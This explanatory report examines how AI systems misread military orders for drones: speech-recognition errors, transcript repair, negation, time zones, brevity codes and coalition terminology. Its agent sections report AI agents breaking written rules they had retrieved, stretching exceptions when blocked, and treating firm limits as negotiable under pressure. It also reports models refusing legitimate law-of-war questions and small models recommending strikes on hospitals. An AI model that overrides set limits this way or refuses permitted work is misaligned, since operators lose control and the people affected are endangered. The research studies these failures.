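The gains mostly did not carry over to other recordings. The small model that had reached a 9.8% error rate still had error rates of 51% and 57% on two other collections of air traffic speech, which had different accents and vocabulary. A coalition would probably need recordings from each of its members, and a unit that moves to a new region would have to add the place names there.

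Nareddy and colleagues consider 26% too high for reliable use. Part of the larger improvement they also report, from 68.5% to 26.3%, comes from standardising the text before scoring, for example by treating "take-off" and "takeoff" as the same word. The average also covers speech that varies widely in difficulty. Before fine-tuning, the large model's error rate was about 24% on interviews and 65% on landing briefings and checklists, which are much more like spoken orders.

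There is less evidence from military radio. *Analyzing the Impact of HF-Specific Signal Degradation on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Fritz, Cornaggia-Urrigshardt and colleagues, 2024) tested a modern recogniser on speech sent by high-frequency radio, under several kinds of distortion. The intended use was reconnaissance, where software transcribes intercepted conversations, and the paper concluded that current recognisers still have limitations for this use.

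The type of radio also affects how suddenly errors appear. *RADE* (2025) used Whisper to score speech over simulated high-frequency links. As the signal weakened, analogue speech got worse gradually, while an existing digital voice system broke down abruptly. With a digital radio of that kind, a recogniser could work well at one spot and fail a little farther away.

None of these tests involved gunfire or a speaker in danger. People under fire may shout, pant or leave sentences unfinished, so the error rates would probably be higher. Background voices are also a problem. When Mansoor and colleagues used recordings from a distant microphone in a room where several people were talking, error rates ranged from 39% to 95%. A headset microphone close to the mouth should do much better, but a command post is also full of people talking.

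### Repairing a bad transcript

A second language model can correct the transcript before the drone acts on it. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*. They generated spoken commands with synthetic voices in 11 accents, transcribed them with Whisper, and had a small language model convert each transcript into an action and a target. The model could choose among 13 actions, such as "inspect" and "land", and nine targets, such as "drone two" and "team red". In half of the tests, they also instructed the model to correct for words that sound alike, so that "drone too" would become "drone two".

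| | Without sound-alike correction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and target both right, clean audio | 51% | 70% |
| Action and target both right, noisy audio | 42% | 63% |
| Critical commands executed by mistake, clean audio | 32% | 7% |
| Critical commands executed by mistake, noisy audio | 41% | 15% |

The correction helped a lot, but the model still got three commands in ten wrong even without noise. Ameri and colleagues were aiming for no mistaken critical commands, such as an unintended landing. The test was artificially hard in some ways, since the team deliberately left the target out of 15% of commands and some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand. It was easier in another way, because the synthetic voices never sounded afraid or out of breath. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) notes that most tests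 of drone control combining speech recognition with language models have taken place in controlled or simulated settings.

A model can repair a transcript that still contains enough of the original order. Ameri's team found "Sophie" where the speaker had said "show feed", which a model can fix because only one command in a list of drone commands sounds like "Sophie". But Whisper also turned "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". That transcript has lost the number, so a model that outputs "drone four" is guessing and could just as easily output "drone five".

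Repairing a transcript can also reverse an order. If the transcript reads "Do cross the river unless Bravo Two reports contact", a language model may well add "not" after "Do", because the sentence sounds odd without it. That would be correct for the example order. But if the commander wanted the drone to cross unless Bravo Two reported contact, the added "not" would forbid the crossing unless there was contact. It is impossible to tell from the transcript alone which version the commander said, and the repaired sentence reads fluently even when it is wrong.

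Ameri's design lowers the model's confidence whenever it has corrected a word, so more corrected commands lead to a question. Jiang and colleagues use a stricter check. The language model must quote the words in the transcript that support each important field, and a simple program blanks any field without a matching quote. This would stop a model from inventing an end time for the surveillance, but it would not catch a missing "not", because the faulty transcript contains "cross the river". To catch that error, the operator would need to see the correction, or the drone could play back the original recording.

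### Choosing words that are hard to confuse

Long before speech recognition, armies used "Bravo", "Delta" and "Papa" over the radio because the letters B, D and P are easy to confuse. Ameri and colleagues found the same pattern in their commands. Their system recognised "altitude" almost perfectly even with noise, but often missed "zoom", which Whisper transcribed as "some", among other things. Longer and more distinctive command words would therefore be an easy improvement.

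Some radio conventions that help people may cause errors in a recogniser trained on everyday speech. For example, radio operators often pronounce "three" as "tree", which a recogniser may transcribe as "tree". Software can easily correct this in a grid reference, where only letters and digits make sense, but a wrong digit is no easier to detect than in a typed order.

A restricted vocabulary also protects against hallucinated text, since software can reject phrases that aren't on the list, such as "thanks for watching". But operators don't always stick to the list. In Ameri's tests, phrases such as "halt" could lead to either "suspend", which makes the drone hover, or "abort", which makes it return or land. A short list also can't cover every bridge and vehicle an order might mention.

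### Skipping the transcript

Some models go directly from speech to an action, without transcribing it first. Henry, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users*, recorded 29 pairs of French students while one student in each pair steered a small drone and the other gave spoken directions. The model had to choose among six directions and "no command". On 250 clear commands, the best direct model reported in detail was right 93% of the time and took 7 milliseconds. Whisper followed by a text classifier was right 79% of the time and took 202 milliseconds.

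Whisper's word error rate on these recordings was only 6.6%, so Henry and colleagues argue that transcription errors alone can't explain the gap. But the same text classifier reached 96% on transcripts made by hand, which suggests that Whisper's errors caused most of it. In a command of one or two words, a single wrong word can change the direction.

The direct model also made mistakes, often confusing left and right. It took one speaker's "à gauche" (to the left) to mean "up", apparently because the vowel resembled the one in "haut" (up). It produces no transcript, so a readback can show the chosen action but not the words that led to it. Its seven possible answers cannot express an order about a white truck and a bridge, although larger models that accept audio could in principle handle one.

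The two methods could also check each other. They never both failed on the same clear command, so a drone that acted only when they agreed would have made no mistakes in this test. But it would have had to ask about the roughly 28% of commands on which they disagreed.

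## Do models respect negations, conditions and time limits?

Even with a perfect transcript of the example order, software has to work out what the order forbids, what it allows and when. "Do not cross the river unless Bravo Two reports contact" is a ban with an exception, and "From 1400" sets a start time without a time zone. The best language models now handle such rules well in logic tests that state them explicitly. Robots and agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps) still break many of them.

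### What the river order allows

The drone must stay on the near bank of the river until Bravo Two reports contact. After the report it may cross, but the order doesn't require it to. If the white truck is still parked on the near bank, there is no reason for the drone to cross.

In strict logic, the river order covers only the time before the report, but listeners infer that crossing is permitted afterward. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar inference with promises, where people usually take "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars" to mean that you won't get the money if you don't mow the lawn. Inferring "may cross" from the river order is just as natural, but inferring "must cross" is a mistake. "Cross if Bravo Two reports contact" would require crossing after the report. "Cross only if Bravo Two reports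 contact" sets the same limit as the original order, though it hints that the commander would like a crossing.

| Misreading | What the order becomes | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" is lost | "Cross the river unless Bravo Two reports contact" | Cross at once, because nobody has reported contact |
| "Unless" becomes "until" | "Do not cross until Bravo Two reports contact" | Cross at 1900 because of a brief contact at 1410 |
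| Permission becomes a command | "Cross when Bravo Two reports contact" | Abandon the truck and cross |
| The exception moves to the first sentence | "Watch the truck unless Bravo Two reports contact" | Stop watching just as the fighting starts |
| The start time moves to the second sentence | "From 1400, do not cross the river" | Cross at 1345 on its way to the bridge |
| 1400 local becomes 1400 Zulu | "From 1400 UTC, watch the truck" | Arrive hours early or late |

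The second row is a matter of degree, since English "unless" doesn't settle how long the permission lasts. Temporal logic, a notation that some robot planners use, forces a choice. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) has language models translate sentences into it with symbols that include `!` (not), `|` (or), `->` (implies), `G` (always), `F` (eventually) and `U` (until). In those symbols, the order could become any of these:

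```
the first report ends the ban for good:    (!cross U report) | G !cross
crossing only while a report is current:   G (cross -> report)
every report requires a crossing:          G (report -> F cross)
```

The first two are defensible, but the third turns the permission into a command. The second half of the first formula is easy to leave out, but without it, `!cross U report` requires a report to arrive eventually, so a planner would count the mission as a failure if Bravo Two never reported.

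Tests that count violations can't detect the third misreading, because after a report both crossing and staying comply with the order. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) left permissions out of its dataset for a related reason. The models it tested had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, and there is no card to check for a permission. A useful test of the river order would have to record whether the drone crossed when it didn't need to.

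The order also has a safe default if the radio fails, because the drone stays put until it gets a report, even if Bravo Two is in contact with the enemy and can't get through. If "not" is lost, the drone crosses when no report arrives.

### 1400 on whose clock?

Military times often carry a letter for the time zone, such as Z for Zulu, or UTC, but the example order has none. On Oahu, which is ten hours behind UTC, 1400 Zulu is four in the morning. A small drone that started at that hour would run out of battery long before the truck was due.

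Ordinary software converts between time zones reliably once it knows which one the speaker meant. The risk is that a language model will guess a plausible zone when none is stated. No published test appears to measure how often models confuse local time with Zulu.

The closest work concerns other aspects of timing. *T3 Planner* (2025) handles robot instructions with deadlines, durations and no-go regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro translates them into a form of temporal logic, and people trained in formal methods check the result, which would be impractical for every military radio message. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested what 17 language models infer from linking words. The models' results on time words were inconsistent. They did better on the class of linking words that includes "if", but only one model scored above 75% on both kinds in that class.

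### Captions rarely mention what is absent

An order can also use negation to describe its target, as in "the truck with no trailer". Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle negation in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, using NegBench, a collection of about 79,000 items based on photographs, videos, chest X-rays and generated pictures. Most of the models they tested were versions of CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, much as drone software might score candidate trucks.

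In one task, the model had to pick the correct caption out of four. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption stated that something was present, and 3% when it stated that something was absent. Guessing would score 25%, but CLIP did worse because it largely failed to account for "not". It rated "This image does not include a person" as a good match for a picture of a person because the caption mentions a person. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

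Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training data, because people caption photographs with what is in them and rarely mention what is absent. Retraining CLIP on millions of synthetic captions that mention absent objects raised its overall score on another set of photographs from 39% to 54%. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the way these models compare images with text is also at fault. The retraining result is compatible with that, because the model still got nearly half the questions wrong.

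LLaVA, which passes the image to a language model, did much better than CLIP on the same task. But when Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 20 vision-language models 7,379 two-choice questions in *NegVQA*, the models did substantially worse on questions that contained a negation. Within model families, results first got worse as the models grew larger, then improved.

### Where text models have caught up

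In September 2026, *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 120 logic puzzles with rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". The models were told which of four interpretations of "not" to use. Under one of them, anything that can't be proved counts as false, much as a drone might treat silence from Bravo Two as proof that there was no contact. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle correctly under all four interpretations. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, and changing the order of the rules often changed their answers. A drone that has to work without a link may depend on a model that performs more like the open models.

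A month later, the same Claude model did poorly on a simpler-looking test. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer under negation for about 40% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 52%. A person might also take such an odd question for a slip and answer "Madrid", so these figures probably overstate how often the models would ignore "not" in a sensible order.

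Yoon and colleagues' explanation is still worrying. Inside the open models they examined, "not" weakened the original answer and strengthened a favourite alternative, such as Paris, but the models did not use the original answer to work out what to exclude. When a model was very confident in "Madrid", the weakening was often not enough to change the answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly found that models react to "not" internally even when their answers don't show it. If a unit has discussed the north bridge all morning, phrasing an order as "any bridge except the north one" might be risky.

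Wording also affects judgements about what someone should do. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) put 14 ethical dilemmas to 23 models in four wordings, including "should" and "should not". Some models endorsed an action 80% to 97% of the time even when asked whether the person should not do it. Small open models were about twice as inconsistent as commercial ones, but the commercial models varied widely too. In the war scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash gave consistent answers across the wordings, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's support for the action shifted by 88 percentage points. Two of the four wordings also mention the goal of the action, which may explain some of that shift, so it may not all come from mishandling "not".

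More reasoning seems to help models with complicated conditions. *LogicIF* (2025) found that it improved compliance with instructions full of nested logic, and it made some models more consistent in Elkins and Chun's tests. It also takes time, which matters when there is little time left to act.

### Robots that do the forbidden thing

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement, are much less reliable at following negations. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, built ten simulated scenarios with pairs of ordinary and negated instructions. In one, a robot has to place any food except the chips on a plate. The table gives success rates for π0.5, the best of the three models at ordinary instructions.

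| Version of π0.5 | Ordinary instructions | Negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary instructions only | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| Same, with a small model rewording each instruction | 71.6% | 55.7% |
| Also trained on demonstrations of negated instructions | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| With added layers that adjust for negation | 92.5% | 88.5% |

A robot picking at random from a hamburger, fries and chips would obey the instruction two-thirds of the time. A score of 2.6% suggests that naming an object mostly makes the robot reach for it, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A physical robot arm showed the same pattern, succeeding on 91.6% of ordinary instructions and 12.4% of negated ones. The added layers raised its success on negated instructions to 88.8%.

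The fix takes under five hours of training, compared with 180 for the extra demonstrations. However, Li and colleagues adapted the robot to a given set of negated instructions. An army can't list every ban in advance, and the results don't show how the robot would handle a new one.

An order to act "from 1400" requires a robot to wait until then, which is even harder for these robots. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six robot models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every run, and five of them completed an unrequested task in 30% to 94% of runs. Their training explains much of this, since every example paired an instruction with a movement.

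Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of the six models from moving. A separate program compared the robot's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and froze the arm if they were nearly the same. This worked for five of the six models when the instruction was empty or meaningless. But some meaningful instructions also call for no movement yet, such as "From 1400, watch the white truck."

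A drone that runs on coordinates and preset behaviours should avoid the worst of these errors, because its autopilot can wait for a set time. The robot results apply most directly to designs that turn words straight into motion.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) distinguishes understanding a negative instruction from following it, and agents often do only the first. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined 1,016 cases in which persistent agents broke a written rule while doing office-style work. In 99% of them, the agent had retrieved text containing the rule. In 87 of the 98 cases examined closely, the agent had written the rule in its own reasoning before breaking it. Such an agent could therefore read back its orders correctly and still violate them.

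Agents most often violated a rule by using an exception after the normal way of doing the task was blocked. One agent did this after noting that the exception was meant for payments a bank had returned. The river order has an exception too. If the truck drives over the bridge and Bravo Two has reported nothing, an agent might accept a report from Bravo Three instead.

Models are worse at respecting limits under pressure, and few military orders come without urgency. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that began to treat a firm limit as negotiable after repeated setbacks in an urgent task. In the same deadlock without urgency, they refused and explained that no permitted option remained.

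Violations also happen well before the end of a task. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranged care on behalf of patients and had a playbook on when to get consent. They read it in 76% of runs and still often broke it. In runs that achieved every required outcome, the median first breach came 42% of the way through. Runs with a breach were longer than runs without one (80 steps against 56), so the agents weren't simply taking shortcuts.

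Another cause is the amount of conversation that follows a rule. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with a safety rule, such as getting approval before deleting any email, and had them resume the task later. After a long, harmless conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task in violation of the rule 12.4% of the time if the user didn't restate the rule and 1.0% if the user did. After a short conversation, the rate was 1.0% either way. The long conversation histories were only about 6,000 tokens (word fragments), which a busy radio net could produce in well under an hour.

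Shen and colleagues show that small risks add up over repeated opportunities, as they do over the stages of processing an order. A drone with a 1% chance of wrongly crossing the river each time it updates its route would have a 63% chance of doing so within 100 updates.

Long-running agents also shorten their own histories to save space, which can delete a rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. None broke a rule while the full history was in view, but the violation rate was 30% after a model had summarised the history. In a check with five of the models, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule, in both ordinary and deliberately manipulated runs, and 38% when the summary omitted it.

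Violation rates depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, rates stayed between 7% and 13% across three acting models, while summaries by DeepSeek led to rates between 33% and 93%. Summarization led to far more violations of house rules, such as a spending limit, than of rules against things models tend to refuse anyway, such as leaking a password file. A ban on crossing a particular river is a house rule, since a model's training gives it no other reason to avoid that river.

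Some limits may never be spoken, for example if a river is marked as a boundary on the map. In one test in *SEAM* (2026), agents had to combine facts from two screens to recognise a limit, such as a £120 course and a customer's £105 credit. They broke the limit in at least 92.6% of runs, although in some cases they seem to have judged that it wasn't binding.

All of these agents worked with emails, payments and files, so their error rates won't carry over to drones. The mechanism probably does, because a drone's language model would also work from a growing record of messages. (Orders that later orders change or cancel raise further problems.)

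### What each remedy catches

The simplest remedy is to state what the drone should do. "Stay on the south bank" has no "not" for the model to miss, and *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) cites earlier evidence that positive paraphrases can improve models' performance. The paper also found that "do not", "avoid" and "exclude" led to different levels of compliance with the same requirement. But a positive version must name the bank the drone is on, and it tends to add a time limit with "until". It is also safer for the speaker to choose the wording than for software to convert it. In Li's tests, automatic rewording left 44% of negated instructions unfulfilled and caused new failures on ordinary ones.

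A second remedy is to store each limit in separate fields and have a fixed program check them before every action. The form for the example order would need more fields than the earlier one had:

```
forbidden:     cross river
in force:      on receipt of the order
lifted by:     contact report from Bravo Two
lifted until:  (none given)
then:          crossing allowed, not required
watch from:    14:00, time zone (none given)
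```

Shen and colleagues built a similar system for office tasks. A language model records where each rule applies, what triggers it and what it requires, then restores the relevant rules when a task resumes. A fixed check then repairs or blocks any action that would break a rule. With this system, GPT-5.5 had no violations in the test and safely completed 94% of tasks, up from 76%. The violation rate for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 31% to 1.9%, whereas a simple reminder in the prompt only lowered it to 28%. Chen reduced violations to zero by reinserting the rule after every summary, which added about 47 tokens.

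The fields can also be written as temporal logic, which lets a planner guarantee that a route obeys them. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) does the translation with a small classifier that answers a series of fixed questions. The classifier matched or beat the best language models that can run locally, using as little as a tenth of the time and energy. The guarantee covers only the formula, so if the translation drops the "not" from "do not cross the river", the planner will route the drone over the river and prove that the route obeys the formula.

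The third remedy is a limit outside the model, such as a geofence, which is a boundary the autopilot will not cross whatever commands the model outputs.

| Misreading | Positive wording | Stored fields and a fixed check | Geofence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" is lost | Less likely | Caught if the field is right | Caught |
| The model forgets the ban | No help | Caught | Caught |
| "Unless" becomes "until" | May cause it | Caught if the permission has an end time | Caught if the fence closes again |
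| Permission becomes a command | Less likely with "you may cross" | Caught if "allowed" and "required" are separate | Missed, because the fence is open |
| The exception moves to the surveillance | Less likely with "keep watching throughout" | Visible in a readback | Missed |
| The start time moves to the ban | No help | Caught if the ban has its own start time | Caught if the fence is up before take-off |
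| Local time becomes Zulu | No help | Caught if the zone is compulsory | Missed |

For the last row, a countdown would be a better readback than a clock time. An operator might approve "start 1400" without thinking, but would notice that "starts in 14 hours 25 minutes" is wrong when the truck is due in 25 minutes.

A geofence works only if someone sets it independently of the language model, because a model that misreads the order and draws the fence from it will put the fence in the wrong place. A geofence also depends on the drone being able to determine its position, which jamming of satellite navigation can prevent. It restricts where the drone flies but not where its camera points.

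Someone or something also has to decide when to lift the ban. If Bravo Two radios "I can hear shooting across the river", the fixed check can't determine whether that counts as a contact report. A language model could make that judgement, but the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke rules most often by interpreting exceptions too broadly. The operator could instead make the judgement and lift the ban with a button, which would add a few seconds' delay.

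## Do models understand military jargon, brevity codes and coalition languages?

Armed forces use the word "contact" in several ways, so whether shooting across the river counts as a contact report depends on which meaning applies. Soldiers learn this from training and the rest of the conversation. A large language model's training data probably includes most of the official definitions, because many military manuals are public, but it also includes many sentences that use "contact" to talk about lenses, phone numbers and customer service.

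### Two readings of "reports contact"

Brevity codes are standard words with fixed military meanings that shorten radio messages. The US services share a public list of them, ALSSA's *Brevity* (2025), which gives three meanings for "contact". In general, it means sensor information at a stated position. In air-to-ground work, it confirms that the aircrew has seen a reference point, and in air-to-air work, it means a single radar return within a group.

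None of these involves shooting, but soldiers on the ground often use "contact" to mean meeting the enemy, usually with shots fired. The US Army's *Operational Terms*, a dictionary for commanders and staffs, uses the word in much this way when it defines a feint as making contact solely to deceive the adversary.

| | "Contact" as a sighting | "Contact" as an exchange of fire |
|---|---|---|
| The drone may cross when | Bravo Two detects the enemy | Bravo Two and the enemy are shooting |
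| If the commander meant the other | The drone crosses too early and may give away a patrol that the enemy had not noticed | The drone stays on the near bank while the enemy closes in on Bravo Two |

The reference-point meaning of "contact" could also cause a mistake. Suppose Bravo Two is a helicopter, and a controller asks its crew to find the north bridge. The crew answers "contact", meaning that they can see the bridge. Software set to lift the ban on crossing when Bravo Two says "contact" would then lift it, although nobody has seen an enemy.

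### Ordinary words with fixed meanings

Many other everyday words have a second, official meaning. In the table, the official meaning of "fix" comes from *Operational Terms* and the rest come from the brevity manual.

| Message | Everyday reading | Fixed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix the truck" | Repair it | Keep it from leaving a place for a set period |
| "Repeat" | Say that again | Fire again (to artillery) |
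| "Hold fire" | Don't shoot yet | Stop firing at a target and destroy any missiles already in flight |
| "Visual" | I can see it | I can see a friendly unit (for an enemy, the word is "tally") |
| "Continue" | Go ahead | Carry on with the manoeuvre, with no change in permission to fire |
| "Roger" | Yes | I received your message, which doesn't mean that I will act on it |

The last row matters when a drone reads back its plan. An operator who answers "roger" has only acknowledged hearing it, so software that treats the answer as approval could start a plan the operator is still checking.

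Familiar words are probably more dangerous than obscure ones. A model that doesn't know ANGELS (a friendly aircraft's height in thousands of feet) will often produce output odd enough to notice. But if it takes "visual, white truck" to mean only that somebody can see the truck, its output will make sense while omitting that the truck is friendly.

Paraphrasing can cause similar errors. In the brevity manual, BANDIT means an aircraft identified as an enemy, and the word does not authorise an attack. HOSTILE means an enemy that forces are cleared to fire on. If a language model summarises "bandit" as "hostile aircraft", a natural paraphrase in ordinary English, it changes an identification into permission to fire.

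Some codes are also place names. WINCHESTER means no ordnance remaining, and GENEVA means an aircraft, ship or position whose markings or signals show that the Geneva Conventions protect it. Software that looked up "Geneva" in a gazetteer would interpret it as the Swiss city and miss the warning that should prevent an attack.

Doctrine also distinguishes verbs that a civilian might treat as near-synonyms. The US Army's *Tactical Mission Tasks* (2013) lists destroying, suppressing, fixing and deceiving the enemy as different aims of an attack by fire. Suppressing a machine gun roughly means stopping its crew from using it effectively for a while. A squad crossing open ground needs the suppression to last until it reaches cover, so an armed drone that fires once, misses and leaves has not suppressed the gun. Securing a bridge means keeping the enemy from damaging or destroying it, which could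 take all night.

Abbreviations have the same problem in fewer letters. In *Operational Terms*, EA stands for both "engagement area", where a commander concentrates fire to destroy an enemy force, and "executive agent", a delegation of authority. The brevity manual uses EA for "electromagnetic attack", which includes jamming. Context will usually rule out the executive agent. But a typed warning of "EA near north bridge from 1400" could mean that a drone there will be shot at or that it will lose its radio link, and those call for different precautions. (AI, in the Army's dictionary, is air interdiction.)

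### What the military tests measure

The clearest published example of a model misreading Army terms is in Ruiz and Sell's (2024) *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*. They asked Zephyr, a small general model, how to keep an armoured brigade supplied with Class III and Class V as it advanced. Zephyr interpreted these as consumables and repair parts, but in the Army they mean fuel and ammunition. A brigade supplied on that reading would soon have been unable to move or shoot. Today's best models would almost certainly get the supply classes right, but a single example is little evidence of how often any model makes such mistakes.

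Larger military tests measure other things, such as knowledge of law and ethics. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The strongest models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, scored above 93% in most of the 12 categories. Four weaker models scored between 69% and 84% in most categories, although their overall averages were higher, at 81% to 89%.

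The questions are quite unlike radio messages. One sample question is about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The two wrong answers are that any civilian death makes the attack illegal and that civilian deaths don't matter, so a test-taker could find the right answer by avoiding extremes. Another covers an official's duty to answer questions about a general's financial disclosure.

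A few models refused some questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some about when units may fire, apparently because terms such as "engage" triggered violence filters. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, counting any reply that did not match one of the options. A refusal is at least visible to the operator, who can rephrase the order or use the controls.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The models recommended courses of action, and other language models graded the recommendations using checklists that military lawyers designed. The table shows how often the recommendations complied with the law of armed conflict.

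| Models | Legal compliance |
|---|---|
| Large commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% to 92% |
| Large open models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% to 82% |
| Small models, run on a laptop | 31% to 39% |
| The same small models, compressed to 4 bits | 8% to 15% |

The small models had three to four billion parameters, and a vehicle could plausibly carry the hardware to run them. Even when compressed, which reduces memory use by storing each of a model's internal numbers with fewer bits, they took 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision. Three of the nine tested models also served as judges, so they graded their own answers as well as the other models', but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

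Small models often recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected, which suggests that they missed the significance of a word stated in the scenario. They would probably also handle military jargon worse than large models, but *WARBENCH* did not test this because its scenarios are full written descriptions.

Neither benchmark shows whether a model can interpret a live message, such as the invented order "Weapons tight north of the bridge till Bravo Two's clear." A multiple-choice question with three options can test whether a model knows that "weapons tight" means to fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. To act on the message, the model also has to recognise the phrase as a code, work out which bridge it refers to, and decide whether "clear" means that Bravo Two has left the area or has finished searching it, all without answer options to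 choose from.

Legal compliance is an even weaker measure of comprehension. A drone that misreads "fix the truck" as a request for repairs breaks no law. A model can also understand an order perfectly and still recommend an unlawful way to carry it out. Johns and colleagues limit their claims to structured judgements and note that their test leaves out deception and contested communications.

### When allies share a radio net

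Allies who all speak English may still use different codes. The brevity manual puts one asterisk beside each term whose meaning differs from NATO's and two beside each term that is not a NATO brevity word. "Hold fire" and "weapons" each have one asterisk. Americans use "weapons" to set the rules for firing, while NATO uses it to ask about remaining munitions. FALCONS, the American code for partner nation forces, also has a different meaning in NATO's list, so those forces may misunderstand it.

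Software therefore has to identify the speaker as well as the words. A callsign could indicate the speaker's nationality if the system has an up-to-date list and the recogniser transcribes the callsign correctly. Even then, an American officer on a NATO staff might use either set of meanings.

Non-native speakers can also use an English word in the sense of a similar word in their own language. In French, "contrôler" often means to check, so a French officer who says "control the trucks at the bridge" may want them inspected. German "eventuell" means "possibly", so a German officer who says "we will eventually cross" may mean only that they might. Conventions for times and numbers also differ. A German speaker who says "half three" may mean 2:30, but a British listener would understand 3:30. In a typed order, many Europeans would read "1.500 m" as one and a half kilometres, while an American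 would read it as one and a half metres.

These mistakes produce fluent, plausible orders, so a model is unlikely to flag them. Fixed formats prevent some of them. For example, "1430" avoids the confusion over "half three", although it still needs a time zone.

Code-switching, or changing language in the middle of a conversation, causes fewer problems when the foreign word is obviously foreign. A large model should have no trouble with "the white truck near the *pont nord*". Words that exist in both languages are harder. German "links" means "left", but "check links" on a military net could easily refer to data links. The speech recogniser may already have selected one meaning before the language model receives the text.

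Names from other alphabets can be spelled several ways. Horlivka and Gorlovka are the Ukrainian and Russian forms of the same city's name, and software that matches text exactly would treat them as two places. Similarly, if one report names Yusuf and another Youssef, a model has to decide whether they are the same man, and treating two people as one could be as harmful as the reverse.

Translation can also hide an ambiguity. A German version of "Bravo Two reports contact" might use "Feindkontakt" (contact with the enemy) or "Sichtkontakt" (visual contact). Both are fluent, and a German officer who reads only the translation will not know that the English allowed either meaning. Civilian research gives some reason for concern about terminology more broadly. *Salute the Classic* (2024) found that language models fine-tuned to translate German into English in one subject area got much worse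 in others, and wrong technical terms were a common error. The models are old and the texts were not military, so the study doesn't show how large the drop would be for a current model on a coalition network.

### Glossaries and the example order

The simplest remedy is to put definitions in the model's prompt. *Adaptive Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Moslem, 2023) found that models could adapt to supplied terms while translating, without further training. Armies already have the definitions, so this would be easy to try.

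A usable glossary would have to combine several lists. According to ALSSA's description, the brevity manual leaves out codes that only one service uses. An older edition of the Department of Defense's dictionary excluded brevity words, radio procedure words and terms that only NATO uses. But the more terms a glossary contains, the more often it will match words that the speaker meant in their ordinary sense.

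The example order shows how quickly that can happen. Four of its words closely match entries in the brevity manual.

| Word in the order | Nearest code | What the code means |
|---|---|---|
| watch | WATCHING | An air-defence unit has accepted a target and will engage it once it meets the criteria |
| cross | CROSSING | Two groups of aircraft are converging sideways and will pass each other |
| reports | REPORTED | The information comes from an outside source |
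| contact | CONTACT | Sensor information at the stated position |

Only "contact" could plausibly have its technical sense here. The misreading in the first row is the most worrying because it would turn an order to observe a truck into an assignment to attack something. The manual prints its codes in capitals, which would help software distinguish them from ordinary words in text but not in speech over a radio.

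Official writers also use these words in their ordinary senses. *Operational Terms* includes a definition of a raid as an operation that may "secure information", where "secure" means "obtain". Substituting the doctrinal meaning from a glossary would change the raiders' task from collecting information to guarding it.

A safer glossary would offer the model possible meanings without substituting them into the order. Each entry could list the kind of operation, the country and the edition it comes from. The model would then consider the code meaning of "watching" when an air-defence battery is talking, but not when a platoon is directing a surveillance drone. Developers would also need to test the glossary on plain speech, because a system that found codes everywhere would score well on a test containing only real codes.

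### Fine-tuning and looking things up

Fine-tuning trains the model itself on military usage. Ruiz and Sell fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 500,000 questions and answers, which a larger model generated from more than 4,300 unclassified Army documents. The table compares their model, TRACLM, with a general version of Mistral 7B and with Llama 3 8B, a general model of similar size.

| Model | Army exam questions | Judging whether one sentence follows another |
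|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v3 | 69.9% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9% | 59.5% |

TRACLM scored nine points higher on the exam questions than a related general-purpose model, so its Army training probably helped. But Llama 3, which had no Army training, scored three points higher than TRACLM. That lead could be chance, because there were only 577 questions. TRACLM was far better at judging whether sentences belonged together, but that test used Army text, some of which may have resembled its training documents.

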